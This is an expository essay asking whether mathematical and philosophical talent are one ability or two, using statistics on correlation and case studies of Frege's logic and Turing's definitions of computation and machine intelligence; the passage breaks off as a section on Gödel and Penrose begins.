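# Mathematicians Who Became Philosophers: Is Mathematical and Philosophical Talent Shared or Distinct?

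## The question and how it could be answered

Mathematicians have written philosophy since antiquity, and since the late nineteenth century several have changed philosophy itself. Gottlob Frege, who taught mathematics at Jena, invented modern predicate logic. Bertrand Russell took a mathematics degree at Cambridge before he wrote on nearly every branch of philosophy. The Dutch topologist L. E. J. Brouwer tried to rebuild mathematics on a philosophical theory of the mind. Kurt Gödel proved the incompleteness theorems, which show that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some arithmetical sentences undecided and cannot prove its own consistency. He also defended platonism, the view that mathematical objects exist independently of minds. Alan Turing gave an exact definition of computation and later asked whether machines can think. Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist,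 argued from Gödel's work that no computer could reproduce human understanding.

Frege's logic became standard, while most specialists rejected Penrose's argument, so the list of names leaves open whether mathematics and philosophy draw on one talent or two. Mathematical ability here means the capacity to find and prove new mathematical results, or test scores as an approximation of it. Philosophical ability means the capacity to produce and judge good arguments and distinctions on questions with no agreed way to settle them. Whether the talent is shared also matters for recruiting, since some research needs people who are very strong in both fields, and a recruiter would like to know whether to search for one rare talent or two.

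### Four explanations of the overlap

Perhaps there is no overlap to explain. People remember Descartes and Leibniz and forget the thousands of mathematicians who never wrote any philosophy. *why are we mathematicians*, published by the Mathematical Association of America, shows how easily people find explanations for such patterns. It includes a puzzle that presents two groups of philosophers and asks what separates them. The answer is that those in one group never had children, and readers quickly suggested various reasons for this. The piece adds that anyone playing this game has to say how they defined the categories and obtained the lists.

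A more deflationary explanation is that the overlap is real but not special to mathematics and philosophy. People who do well at one kind of mental work tend to do well at others, so the same names should recur across many pairs of fields. Philosophy may show this effect more than most fields because a newcomer can reach its open questions without years of preliminary study. Moving from philosophy to mathematics takes much longer, and a philosopher interested in mathematics is more likely to write about what it means than to prove a new theorem. If philosophers regularly made discoveries at the frontier of mathematics without the usual training, general intelligence and easy entry would not be enough to explain the overlap.

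Another possible explanation for the overlap is historical. For most of their history, mathematics and philosophy were not separate professions, so Leibniz did not have to leave one for the other. *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, an essay from AI Impacts, argues that philosophical work sets the conceptual boundaries of a new field, and that its specialists then mostly have no need to look beyond them. On this view, the overlap should shrink as fields mature. Frege, Russell, Brouwer and Gödel all worked after mathematics had become its own profession, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. But they also worked while the foundations of mathematics were in dispute, so the field's boundaries were, in a sense, unsettled again.

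Finally, mathematics and philosophy may require the same skill. Both mathematicians and philosophers handle abstract concepts, draw distinctions and follow assumptions to their consequences, and one could regard mathematics as philosophy made as precise as possible. Most people in either field would then have only a modest amount of this skill, while those who shape the fields would have a great deal.

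These accounts lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | Eminent people | Ordinary students | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pattern is imaginary | A fair list holds no more double names than chance would give | Little or no link between the two subjects | Little or no link |
| All intelligence correlates | Double names are as common for other pairs of fields that are equally easy to enter | The two subjects correlate about as strongly as either does with other demanding subjects | A link only if AI systems have a general factor of their own, and then with most other skills too |
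| The fields used to be one | Double names cluster before specialisation and thin out after it | No special link today | No prediction |
| The two skills are the same | Double names persist after specialisation, and traffic runs in both directions | A nearly perfect correlation, once one allows for measurement error | Better mathematics brings better philosophy, even after training on mathematics alone |

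The last column is included because a developer can train a model in mathematics and very little else, which no school can do with a child. Much of this training is reinforcement learning on checkable answers, in which the model earns a reward when a program or answer key confirms its result. If the two skills are the same, the model's philosophy should improve along with its mathematics.

More than one of these accounts can be true at once. General intelligence could explain why the link exists, and history could explain why it looks so strong among past thinkers. We would expect mathematicians to tend to be good at philosophy whether the cause was a single skill or general intelligence, so finding that they are does not favour the single skill. Telling the two explanations apart requires measuring how strong the link is.

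### Correlation and the general factor

A correlation coefficient, written *r*, measures how closely two sets of scores move together. It ranges from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means that the scores rise together along an exact straight line, 0 means that they have no straight-line relation, and −1 means that one falls along an exact straight line as the other rises.

Suppose five students score 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 in mathematics and, in the same order, 6, 4, 7, 5 and 8 in philosophy. Both sets average 6. Subtracting the average gives −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 for mathematics and 0, −2, 1, −1, 2 for philosophy. Multiplying each student's pair of numbers and adding the products gives 0 + 2 + 0 − 1 + 4 = 5. To correct for how widely the marks spread, we divide this by the square root of the two sums of squares multiplied together, √(10 × 10) = 10, which gives a correlation of *r* = 0.5. A correlation of that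 size can be real and still be a poor guide to any one person. The best mathematician in this class is also the best philosopher, but the second-best mathematician comes next to last in philosophy.

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren's marks in quite different subjects all correlated positively. He proposed that a single statistical factor accounts for much of this, and psychologists now call it the general factor, or *g*. In the simplest version each score is a weighted sum of *g* and a part specific to the test. Put every quantity on a scale with average 0 and standard deviation 1 (the standard deviation is the usual measure of spread), and suppose that

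mathematics = 0.7 × *g* + 0.71 × (the part specific to mathematics)

philosophy = 0.7 × *g* + 0.71 × (the part specific to philosophy)

where the specific parts have nothing to do with each other or with *g*. The correlation between the two tests is then 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, almost the figure for the five students, and all of it comes from *g*.

Someone whose *g* is one standard deviation above average, whose mathematics-specific part is 1.5 above and whose philosophy-specific part is 1 below would have a mathematics score of 0.7 + 1.07, or about 1.8, well ahead of most people. Her philosophy score would be 0.7 − 0.71, or almost exactly average. So two abilities can correlate substantially across a population and still be distinct, in the sense that a person can have much of one and an ordinary amount of the other. Even when the correlation is high, the best person in one field is usually not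 the best in the other.

A third test helps show whether mathematics and philosophy draw on a single skill. Suppose a test of memory for word lists depends on *g* with a weight of 0.6. The model then implies a correlation of 0.42 between memory and each of the other two tests, and 0.49 between mathematics and philosophy. If researchers instead found 0.70 between mathematics and philosophy, with the memory figures unchanged, the excess would suggest that those two share something that memory does not. Comparisons with other subjects are therefore more informative than the mathematics–philosophy correlation alone.

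Measurement error complicates this, because two noisy tests of the same skill will have a correlation below 1. The standard correction, also Spearman's, divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities, where a test's reliability is the expected correlation between two equivalent versions of it. If the observed correlation is 0.5 and the reliabilities are 0.9 for mathematics and 0.6 for philosophy (examiners agree less about essays than about sums), the corrected correlation is 0.5 / √0.54, or about 0.68, which is still too low for a single skill. But if both reliabilities were as poor as 0.5, the corrected correlation would be 1, and the same data would fit a single skill perfectly. An argument from a modest correlation to two separate talents therefore needs to report the reliabilities.

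*g* summarizes how scores vary among people in a population. It is not a description of an organ or process within an individual, and psychologists still disagree about what produces it.

### What counts as success in philosophy

The arithmetic above depends on philosophy marks, which don't exist for eminent people. "Good at philosophy" can also refer to at least four different achievements.

A work may be true. It may convince competent specialists, which is what "persuasive philosophy" means from here on. It may supply tools that other people use, such as a definition, a notation or a thought experiment. It may also have lasting influence, in that people keep reading it and arguing with it.

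Ideas are often persuasive, useful, influential or true without being all four. The verification principle holds that a statement is meaningless if it is neither a matter of logic nor testable by experience. It convinced many able specialists around 1930, but hardly any philosopher now thinks it true. John Rawls's veil of ignorance asks people to choose rules for a society without knowing their own place in it, and even writers who reject the principles of justice he drew from it use it as a tool. Anselm's proof that God exists by definition has remained influential for more than nine hundred years without persuading most of the philosophers who discuss it. Aristarchus correctly held in the third century BC that the Earth goes round the Sun, but he won almost no followers.

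Ideally, we would judge philosophers by whether their conclusions are true, but we mostly can't tell. A conceptual question, as meant here, has no accessible correct answer and no accepted method, although people can still weigh the arguments. Mathematicians can check a proof, whereas philosophers have to rely on one another's judgement. In practice, then, the evidence about a philosopher's ability is how far they persuaded others, what tools they developed and how much influence they had.

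Philosophers disagree about what makes philosophy good, and some prize exactness above almost everything else. If one of them lists the great philosophers, mathematicians will do well on the list, partly because of the standard used to choose it. Using that list as evidence that mathematical and philosophical talent are correlated would therefore be partly circular.

### Talent, training, interest and reputation

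Even if mathematicians write better philosophy than other people of similar general intelligence, they may not have a talent for it. Talent here means how far a person would get with the same training and interest as everyone else, and nobody observes that directly in an adult.

The philosopher Peter Boghossian and James A. Lindsay, who has a doctorate in mathematics, argue in *Want to Be Good at Philosophy?*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, that studying mathematics makes people better philosophers. One of their examples is that 0.999…, with the nines going on forever, equals 1. Many students dislike this result even though the proofs are easy. A student who accepts it has practised what philosophy requires, which is to follow an argument and then either accept the conclusion or give up an assumption. Boghossian and Lindsay also say that philosophers of cosmology have to understand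 Noether's theorem, which derives the conservation laws of physics from symmetries.

The two examples support different claims. Philosophers need Noether's theorem for one topic, but learning it doesn't help them with ethics. Only the habit of following arguments could carry over to philosophy in general. Boghossian and Lindsay give examples of this but don't compare philosophers who studied mathematics with those who did not.

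Mathematical training could still plausibly make someone a better philosopher. A student who reasons badly in mathematics soon meets someone who can prove the mistake, whereas a philosophy student may reason just as badly for years because the claims are too imprecise for anyone to prove them wrong. But the training could also do harm. Someone used to proofs may refuse to consider a claim until it has a formal model, which in parts of philosophy excludes most of what is worth discussing. Mathematical training might then produce some excellent philosophers and some terrible ones, with little change in the average. A correlation coefficient would miss this wider spread, and a list of famous successes would leave out the failures.

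Talent and training are also hard to separate because people's beliefs about their talent affect how they learn. *The Truth About Mathematical Ability*, an essay by a writer with a doctorate in pure mathematics, claims that misconceptions about mathematical ability seriously interfere with learning mathematics. This is one person's testimony, though it comes from long involvement with the subject. If it is right, two adults with equal talent can score very differently because one of them decided early on that he had no talent.

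Interest is easier to define and easier to mistake for ability. A mathematician who publishes an essay on free will shows an interest in the subject, but not necessarily a talent for philosophy. Many great mathematicians were interested in such questions, which is enough to put them on a list of people who worked in both fields, regardless of the quality of their essays.

Reputation may also be a poor guide to ability. In *How good were the ancient greats?*, a self-described rough draft, Lewis (2015) observes that the people reputed to be the greatest ever in fields including philosophy and mathematics tend to have lived in the distant past. He infers that the greatest people of the past probably had less innate ability than the greatest alive today. That inference is debatable, but the observation alone is a reason not to judge ability by fame, since some people may be famous partly because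 they came early.

The problem is worse for mathematicians who write philosophy, because they are already famous for their mathematics. Readers may open a book on the mind because its author proved a great theorem. A publisher may accept it for the same reason, and reviewers may reply at length to a weak argument. A publisher would reject the same argument from an unknown writer. Over a few decades this produces much-discussed philosophy by great mathematicians, and it would do so even if mathematical and philosophical ability were unrelated.

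Fame distorts some measures of success more than others. It inflates lasting influence most, because it draws attention to a person's work. It wins agreement less reliably, since specialists who read a famous outsider often do so to refute him. The use of tools such as definitions is probably the safest evidence, because people who need a definition for their own work will keep it only if it is useful, whoever wrote it.

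## Frege and Turing: exact definitions of vague notions

Frege and Turing each took a notion that everyone used but nobody could define exactly, and gave it an exact definition. Logicians still rely on Frege's treatment of "every" and "some" and on Turing's definition of a mechanical procedure, often without having read either author. People keep a definition only if it helps them with their own work, and by that measure Frege and Turing probably did better than any other mathematicians who wrote philosophy. Both also wrote less exact philosophy, so we can compare how each did on the two kinds of problem.

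### What Frege took from mathematics

Frege trained in geometry. In his 1873 doctoral thesis at Göttingen, he showed how to represent imaginary points and curves by real ones in the plane. At Jena he lectured on analytic geometry and complex functions. He had a modest career there, becoming an honorary professor in 1896 and never being promoted again. He left no major theorem in geometry or analysis, and many of his contemporaries were stronger mathematicians who had no effect on philosophy.

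According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottlob Frege*, two of Frege's lifelong concerns go back to this early work. One was what happens to a concept when mathematicians extend it to a wider domain. Length, for example, was once thought of as something that fills the space between two points. That idea does not fit negative and imaginary quantities, and Frege noted in 1874 that only certain general laws of addition had survived. His other concern was intuition, meaning the mental pictures on which a proof may implicitly depend. He thought geometry could rest on intuition but arithmetic could not.

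Mathematicians of the time had good reasons to distrust pictures. In 1872 Karl Weierstrass described a function that is continuous everywhere but so jagged that it has no tangent anywhere, and nobody can draw it. In 1817 Bernard Bolzano had used the definition of continuity to prove that a continuous function with both negative and positive values must pass through zero, although a sketch makes this look too obvious to need a proof. Frege wanted the same standard for the basic truths of arithmetic. For that he needed a language in which no appeal to a picture could go unnoticed, and he published one in 1879 as *Begriffsschrift* ("concept notation"), a book few people understood.

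### Function and argument

Logicians since Aristotle had divided a sentence into a subject and a predicate. Frege instead divided it into a function and its arguments, as in mathematics. The expression "( )²" stands for a function whose value is 9 for the argument 3. Frege held that "( ) is prime" also stands for a function, but one whose value is always either truth or falsity. He called functions of this kind concepts, and an object falls under a concept if the function's value for that object is truth. "( ) loves ( )" stands for a function with two arguments.

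From "John loves Mary" we can infer "Something loves Mary" and "John loves something". Aristotelian logic needed separate rules for these inferences, because it treated John as the subject and Mary as part of the predicate. Frege treated both as arguments of the same function, so a single rule covers both inferences: replace a name with a variable and put "there is an *x* such that" in front.

The gain is larger when a sentence contains both "every" and "some". "Every boy loves some girl" can mean that each boy has a girl he loves, possibly a different one for each boy:

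∀*x* (Boy(*x*) → ∃*y* (Girl(*y*) & Loves(*x*, *y*)))

Here ∀*x* means "for every *x*", ∃*y* means "there is a *y*" and the arrow means "if … then". (This is modern notation. Frege's own was two-dimensional, which some scholars think put readers off.) The sentence can also mean that there is one girl whom all the boys love:

∃*y* (Girl(*y*) & ∀*x* (Boy(*x*) → Loves(*x*, *y*)))

Suppose there are two boys, Adam and Ben, and two girls, Clara and Dora. Adam loves only Clara and Ben loves only Dora. Then the formula that begins with "every" is true, and the one that begins with "there is" is false. The two formulas differ only in the order of their parts, and a logic built on subjects and predicates has no good way to express the difference.

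A mathematician of Frege's generation had practice distinguishing statements that differ in the order of "for every" and "there is". A sequence of functions converges at each point if, for every point and every margin of error, there is a stage after which the error stays within the margin. It converges uniformly if, for every margin, there is one such stage that works for all the points. Mathematicians had made mistakes by confusing the two, and anyone who lectured on complex functions had to keep them apart. Philosophers had made the same mistake on other subjects. For example, the argument that everything has a cause, so something causes everything, wrongly moves from "for every … there is" to "there is … for every".

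Frege's analysis also bears on Anselm's proof that God exists by definition. In Frege's logic, "horses exist" means that at least one thing falls under the concept *horse*. Existence is therefore a property of concepts, and one can't list it among a thing's properties alongside power or goodness. Some philosophers think this vindicates Kant, who had objected that existence is not a real predicate.

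### What a number is

In *Die Grundlagen der Arithmetik* (*The Foundations of Arithmetic*, 1884), Frege asked what a number is. He began by asking what we attach numbers to. The same soldiers can be counted as one army, five divisions, twenty regiments or a hundred companies, so the number can't be a property of the soldiers as a physical group. We have to choose a concept, such as "regiment", before we can count, and Frege concluded that a statement of number is about that concept.

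"*Principia Mathematica* has two authors" (it is a later treatise by Russell and Alfred North Whitehead) then means that there are distinct things *x* and *y* that are authors of it, and that any author of it is either *x* or *y*. The analysis replaces the word "two" with only logical words, such as "there are", "any", "or" and "is".

This explains each number separately without explaining number in general. Frege used one-to-one correspondence to explain the general notion. A waiter who puts one knife beside every plate knows that there are as many knives as plates without counting either. Frege held that the number of *F*s equals the number of *G*s exactly when the *F*s can be paired off with the *G*s with nothing left over. Philosophers now call this Hume's Principle. Frege defined zero as the number of things not identical with themselves, since there are none, and one as the number of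 things identical with zero.

He still had to get from individual numbers to all of them. The usual "zero, one, two, and so on" wouldn't do, because "and so on" is as vague as "number". Frege's solution works for any series, such as a line of ancestors. Ann is an ancestor of Bob if Bob has every property that all of Ann's children have and that parents always pass on to their children. This definition avoids the phrase "a finite number of generations", which would have made it circular by using the idea of number. If we replace parenthood with the relation between a number and the next one, the natural numbers are zero and everything that follows it in the series. The principle of mathematical induction then follows from the definition, with no appeal to intuition.

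Frege was stricter about definitions than most mathematicians. He required that one could always replace a defined term with its definition, and that adding the definition should not allow any new proofs about the older terms. He also criticized colleagues who named something before showing that it existed.

### Basic Law V and Russell's paradox

Frege needed one more step to establish logicism, the view that arithmetic follows from logic and definitions alone. He wanted numbers to be objects, and he identified the number of *F*s with an extension. The extension of a concept is roughly the collection of things that fall under it. To reason about extensions, he added an axiom, Basic Law V, to the system of his *Grundgesetze der Arithmetik* (*Basic Laws of Arithmetic*), whose first volume appeared in 1893. As it applies to concepts, the axiom is that the extension of *F* is the same as the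 extension of *G* if and only if exactly the same things fall under *F* and *G*.

It looks harmless. But on 16 June 1902, while Frege was preparing the proofs of the second volume, Russell wrote to tell him that the system contained a contradiction, which can be derived in a few steps.

1. Call *x* an element of *y* if *y* is the extension of some concept under which *x* falls.
2. Some extensions are elements of themselves. The extension of the concept *extension* is itself an extension, so it is one of its own elements. The extension of *spoon* is not a spoon, so it is not.
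3. Let *E* be the concept *extension that is not an element of itself*, and let *e* be the extension of *E*.
4. Suppose *e* is an element of itself. Then *e* is the extension of some concept *G* under which *e* falls. Since *G* and *E* have the same extension, Basic Law V implies that the same things fall under both, so *e* falls under *E*. By the definition of *E*, *e* is not an element of itself.
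5. Suppose instead that *e* is not an element of itself. Then *e* falls under *E*. Since *e* is the extension of *E*, it is an element of itself.

Either supposition leads to its opposite. In standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so Frege's system could prove that 0 = 1.

Basic Law V requires more objects than any domain can contain. If only three objects exist, there are eight ways to choose which of them fall under a concept, from none to all three, and Basic Law V requires a different object for each of the eight. Georg Cantor had already proved that every domain, even an infinite one, has more such choices than objects. Frege tried to repair the axiom by restricting it, but the repair failed.

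Few philosophers now believe that mathematics reduces to logic in the way Frege intended, but much of his work survived. In 1983 Crispin Wright showed how to derive the standard axioms of arithmetic from Hume's Principle, which is consistent. Ten years later Richard Heck found that Frege had done this himself, and had needed Basic Law V only to obtain Hume's Principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frege at best reduced arithmetic to Hume's Principle plus second-order logic (a logic with "every" and "some" for concepts as well as objects). Philosophers still dispute whether Hume's Principle is true by meaning alone, since it implies that there are infinitely many objects, a strong claim to derive from the meaning of a word.

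Frege's version of logicism was therefore false, and Russell could show this in a letter because Frege had stated it so exactly. Many vaguer philosophical systems have lasted for centuries without a comparable refutation.

### Sense and reference

Frege's paper "On Sense and Reference" (1892) deals with a puzzle about identity. In both "117 + 136 = 253" and "253 = 253", the two sides stand for the same number, but only the first equation takes any work to check. Similarly, someone can know that Mark Twain is Mark Twain without knowing that Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens.

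Frege concluded that an expression has both a reference, the thing it stands for, and a sense, the way it presents that thing. "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" have one reference and two senses. This distinction also solves a puzzle about belief. Normally we can swap two names for the same man without turning a truth into a falsehood. But if John knows the name "Mark Twain" from the cover of *Huckleberry Finn* and "Samuel Clemens" from a history class, he may believe that Twain wrote the novel and not believe that Clemens did. Frege held that after "believes that" a name stands for its usual sense. The two names then stand for different things, so swapping them can change whether the sentence is true.

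The distinction does not depend on Basic Law V. It outlived logicism and has been at least as influential as Frege's logic. George and Heck (1998), in *Frege, Gottlob (1848–1925)*, credit Frege more than anyone else with founding analytic philosophy. They stress his influence on Russell, Ludwig Wittgenstein and Rudolf Carnap, and they include his refusal to explain meaning by what goes on in people's minds among the ideas he passed on.

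It is now less clear how much of this came from mathematics. Susanne Bobzien argued in 2021 that Frege took many of his ideas about language from the ancient Stoics, whose views he could have read in Carl Prantl's history of logic. Her case rests on many close parallels between passages, since she has no annotated copy or library record to prove it. If she is right, part of Frege's best-known philosophy came from reading about other philosophers, and mathematics mainly supplied the functions he used to organize it. His theory of sense is also less exact than his theory of number. He stated precisely when two concepts have the same number, but he never gave a test of sameness of sense that satisfied later philosophers.

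### Turing's analysis of a person calculating

Turing was a young Cambridge mathematician who had been a fellow of King's College since 1935. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, he was unknown in mathematical logic until he published on it. He took up the Entscheidungsproblem (decision problem), which came from David Hilbert, the leading mathematician of the time. The problem was whether there is a mechanical procedure that determines, for any formula of the logic descended from Frege's, whether it is provable.

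Turing (1936) had to define "mechanical procedure" because proving a negative answer means ruling out every possible procedure, including those nobody has thought of. A positive answer would not have required a definition, since someone could have presented the procedure and everyone would have recognized it as mechanical. Turing reached his definition by considering a person (a "computer", in the usage of the day) who calculates with pencil and paper according to fixed rules, and asking what such a person can do in a single step.

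The paper can be treated as a long strip of squares with one symbol in each, since arithmetic doesn't essentially depend on the paper being two-dimensional. The person uses only finitely many different symbols. If there were infinitely many, some would differ too slightly for anyone to tell them apart, and a string of simple symbols can replace a complicated one, as in "253".

The person also has only finitely many relevant states of mind, for a similar reason. If there were infinitely many, some would be arbitrarily close together and the person would confuse them. If a calculation seems to need a more complicated state of mind, the person can write more on the paper instead.

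The person can take in only a limited number of squares at a glance. For example, nobody can see immediately whether two rows of fifteen or sixteen nines are equally long. They have to go through the rows piece by piece, which takes several steps.

In each step, the person changes at most one symbol, shifts attention to squares within a fixed distance, and may enter another state of mind. The symbols in view and the current state of mind together determine the step.

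Under these conditions, a finite table can replace the person. For example, a device can add one to a binary number by following a rule that starts at the last digit. If the digit is 1, the device changes it to 0, moves one square left and applies the rule again. If the digit is 0 or the square is blank, it writes 1 and stops. Applied to 1011 (eleven), the rule changes the last two digits to 0 and the next to 1, which gives 1100 (twelve). We now call a device that follows such a table a Turing machine. Turing also described a universal machine, which can read the table of any other machine from its tape and do what that machine would do.

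Turing gave another version of the argument for anyone uneasy about "states of mind". In it, the person does one step at a sitting, then goes away and forgets everything, so before leaving he must write a note explaining how to continue. The note replaces the state of mind, and anyone can read it.

This definition allowed Turing to settle Hilbert's problem. For each machine he constructed a logical formula that is provable exactly when the machine ever prints a 0. A procedure for deciding provability would therefore also decide which machines ever print a 0, and he had already shown that no machine can do that. The usual modern argument for results of this kind resembles Russell's paradox. If a machine could predict what any machine does when given its own description, someone could build a second machine that uses the first machine's prediction and does the opposite. Given its own description,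 the second machine would make the prediction about itself false. Such a contradiction was a disaster for Frege because it followed from his axioms, but for Turing it refuted only the assumption that the predicting machine exists.

### Why it convinced Gödel

Alonzo Church, a logician at Princeton, had proposed a definition before Turing. He identified the effectively calculable functions with those definable in his own formal calculus, and reached the same negative answer to Hilbert's question. Turing added an appendix to his paper outlining a proof that his definition and Church's cover exactly the same sequences.

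Yet Church's proposal left Gödel dissatisfied. Long Chen recounts in *Intuition and Ingenuity* (2022) that only Turing's analysis completely convinced Gödel, who later called it a "precise and unquestionably adequate definition". The contrast between his views of Church and Turing is a little less sharp than this suggests, because, as Wilfried Sieg points out, Gödel credited Jacques Herbrand, Church and Turing together in a manuscript that probably dates from the 1930s.

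The difference probably comes from where each argument starts. One could support Church's definition by observing that it fit every calculable function anyone had tried and that other definitions agreed with it. That is good evidence, but all these definitions could still miss the same thing. Turing started from what a person does when calculating, so someone who doubts his definition has to find a step that a rule-following person could take and that breaks one of his conditions. It is very hard to think of one.

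The result was also useful to Gödel, who had proved incompleteness for a particular kind of formal system and wanted to state it for all formal systems. A formal system is one in which a mechanical procedure can check proofs, so the general theorem required a clear notion of a mechanical procedure. According to Sieg's *Gödel’s Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)*, this is why Turing machines give the incompleteness theorems what Gödel considered their "most satisfactory form".

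### The charge of a philosophical error

In 1972 Gödel published a short note accusing Turing of a "philosophical error". The logician Wilfrid Hodges writes in *Turing's philosophical error?* (1998) that Gödel praised Turing's work but spent much of his career looking for gaps in its argument.

Gödel read Turing's 1936 paper as an argument that mental procedures can't go beyond mechanical ones. He objected that the mind is constantly developing. People come to understand abstract terms more precisely as they use them, and they acquire new ones. The number of distinguishable states of mind might therefore be finite at every stage and still grow without limit. His example was set theory, where mathematicians keep formulating stronger axioms about infinite sets. He conceded that nobody yet understood this process well enough to turn it into a definite procedure.

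Stephen Kleene, a founder of computability theory, called the idea "pie in the sky". He argued that an algorithm consists of instructions that one person can communicate in full to another before the calculation starts, so a procedure that depends on future growth in understanding does not qualify. Hao Wang thought the number of states was irrelevant. Even if the states multiply forever, they may do so in a computable way, and then a single machine that modifies itself could match the growth.

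Other commentators have tried to reconcile Gödel's praise with his complaint. Solomon Feferman reads Gödel as rejecting the argument from states of mind and accepting the one from written notes. Oron Shagrir holds that Gödel accepted Turing's analysis of calculation and objected only to basing it on the limits of human cognition. Chen finds the division into separate arguments artificial, since Turing presented the version with notes as a modification of the same argument. Chen also points out that Turing assumed only that a finite number of mental states matter for computing, and never denied that a mind could have infinitely many.

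In 1965 Gödel gave the best reason not to worry about Turing's definition. He wrote that whether finite but non-mechanical procedures exist has nothing to do with whether Turing had correctly defined the mechanical ones. If Gödel's 1972 charge is right, it counts against a thesis about the mind that Turing may not have held in 1936.

### The imitation game

Fourteen years after his analysis of calculation, Turing (1950) asked in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* whether machines can think. He proposed replacing this question with a different one instead of analysing the notion of thinking. He thought it absurd to settle the meaning of "think" by looking at how people use the word, which he wrote would amount to taking a Gallup poll.

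Turing called the question "Can machines think?" "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with one about a party game. In the game, a man and a woman sit in one room and exchange typewritten messages with an interrogator in another. The interrogator tries to work out which of them is the woman, while the man tries to mislead him and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play well enough that an average interrogator, after five minutes of questions, would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly.

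Much of the paper consists of objections and replies. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing answered that if the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine, then nobody can be sure that other people think either. He said that we instead follow a polite convention that everyone thinks. He then imagined an oral examination in which a machine defends its sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a winter's day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call such answers an easy contrivance.

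Turing's reply to Jefferson is lively but weaker than it seems. Jefferson could accept that we infer other people's feelings from their behaviour, but add that we also know they have brains like ours, which a machine that behaved the same way would lack.

Turing's reply to Ada Lovelace, which uses a theorem, is stronger. She had written in 1843 that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that he never completed, could not originate anything and could do only what we know how to order it to do. Turing pointed out that the engine was a universal machine. If any digital computer can think for itself, the engine could have imitated that computer, given enough storage and speed. What people knew how to program in 1843 therefore did not limit what the engine could do. He answered a variant of her objection, that machines never surprise us, by saying that they surprised him very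 often, and that philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone to assume that whoever knows a fact knows all its consequences at once.

In the oddest passage, Turing wrote that the statistical evidence for telepathy was "overwhelming", and he considered telepathy quite a strong objection to thinking machines. A telepathic man might name the suit of a hidden card correctly 130 times out of 400, while a machine could only guess. Turing proposed putting the competitors in a "telepathy-proof room" to solve this. The text gives no clear sign that he was joking, though some readers suspect he was.

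His numbers are sensible. Random guessing gives 100 correct answers on average with a standard deviation of about 8.7, so luck would produce 130 or more about once in 2,200 attempts. But he seems to have misjudged whether to trust the experiments. In 1978 Betty Markwick found strong evidence that Samuel Soal, a fellow mathematician who had run the best-known British ones, had manipulated his data.

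### Why specialists accepted one and not the other

Almost all logicians adopted the 1936 definition, and it is a standard example of making an informal concept exact. The 1950 paper became one of the most discussed in the philosophy of mind, and readers still disagree about what Turing meant it to establish. The biographer Andrew Hodges and the psychologist Robert French, among others, have described the game as an operational definition of thinking or intelligence, one that equates it with passing a test. Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, finds no textual evidence for this and argues that Turing offered only a criterion. The text supports Copeland, because Turing allowed that a machine might think very differently from us and fail the game, and he claimed only that we need not worry about this if some machine succeeds.

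Even as a criterion, the game convinced fewer specialists than Turing's analysis of calculation did. The philosopher Ned Block later imagined a machine that looks up its replies in a table of every sensible conversation of a given length. The table would be finite, though far too large to build. The machine would play the game well, but Block argued that it would have no more intelligence than a toaster.

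Since Turing wrote both papers, the difference probably lies more in the subjects than in his talent. People who learned long division at school agree about what it is to follow a rule without using judgement, but they have never agreed about what it is to think, or whether it requires feeling. In 1936 Turing could appeal to that shared understanding of rule-following at each step, whereas in 1950 he had to set the ordinary notion of thinking aside. Church's independent definition also supported his analysis of calculation, which could be refuted by a single function that people agree anyone could calculate by rule but that no Turing machine can compute. Nobody has found one in ninety years. No result of the imitation game would be as decisive, because a critic can deny that a successful machine thinks, and Turing himself allowed that an unsuccessful one might.

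Turing knew his case was weaker this time. He admitted he had no very convincing positive arguments, and he described two of his analogies as "recitations tending to produce belief".

### Philosophy, or mathematics with a good definition?

A sceptic could say that mathematics deserves the credit for these successes. Mathematicians choose definitions all the time, and choosing a good one is often the hardest part of a proof. Bolzano needed the right definition of continuity for his theorem, and nobody calls that theorem philosophy. On this view, Frege and Turing did the same for number and calculation, and their definitions survived because of the theorems that followed. The sceptic could add that they had no special advantage on questions that a definition could not settle.

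This is partly right, but it can't explain why Gödel preferred Turing's definition to Church's. The two definitions are mathematically equivalent, so no theorem about which functions are computable could favour one over the other. Turing added a good argument that the exact definition matches the vague notion. There is no agreed method for settling that question, and nobody can prove the match, because a proof needs exact notions on both sides. Turing had to decide which features of a person calculating at a desk are essential to calculation and which are incidental, and defend those choices in ordinary prose.

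Frege faced the same task. His example of the army and its regiments proves no theorem, yet it persuades most readers that counting requires a concept. He also insisted on asking whether a formal definition fits the original notion, when better mathematicians did not care. In their dispute over the axioms of geometry, Hilbert was content to let the words in an axiom mean anything that made the axioms true. Frege objected that a thought has a definite content and cannot be reinterpreted. Hilbert, looking only at the form, would find no logical connection between "she had a nightmare" and "she had a dream", while Frege would say that the second follows from the first because of what a nightmare is. Hilbert's method was good for his purpose, which was to show that axioms do not contradict one another, but Patricia Blanchette has pointed out that Frege's project needed more. Deriving a formula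 from logical laws shows something about arithmetic only if the formula is a good analysis of the arithmetical statement, and the derivation does not settle whether it is.

So the work required philosophical skill, though of a fairly narrow kind that is useful where people already agree on the clear cases. Mathematical ability was evidently not enough. Hilbert had posed the decision problem without saying what a procedure is, and Church and Gödel had exact definitions but lacked Turing's argument for them. Only Emil Post, working independently in New York, published something close to that argument in 1936.

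## Gödel and Penrose: philosophical conclusions drawn from a theorem

Gödel and Penrose started with an exact theorem and argued from it to conclusions about the human mind, whereas Frege and Turing started with a vague notion and made it exact. Nobody in the dispute over Gödel's and Penrose's conclusions doubts the theorem, so the disagreement is about the arguments built on it. Both men believed that the mind is more than a computer, but only Penrose claimed to have proved it, and hardly any logicians agree that he did. Gödel claimed to have proved something weaker, which many logicians accept, at least in a careful version.

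### A sentence that asserts its own unprovability

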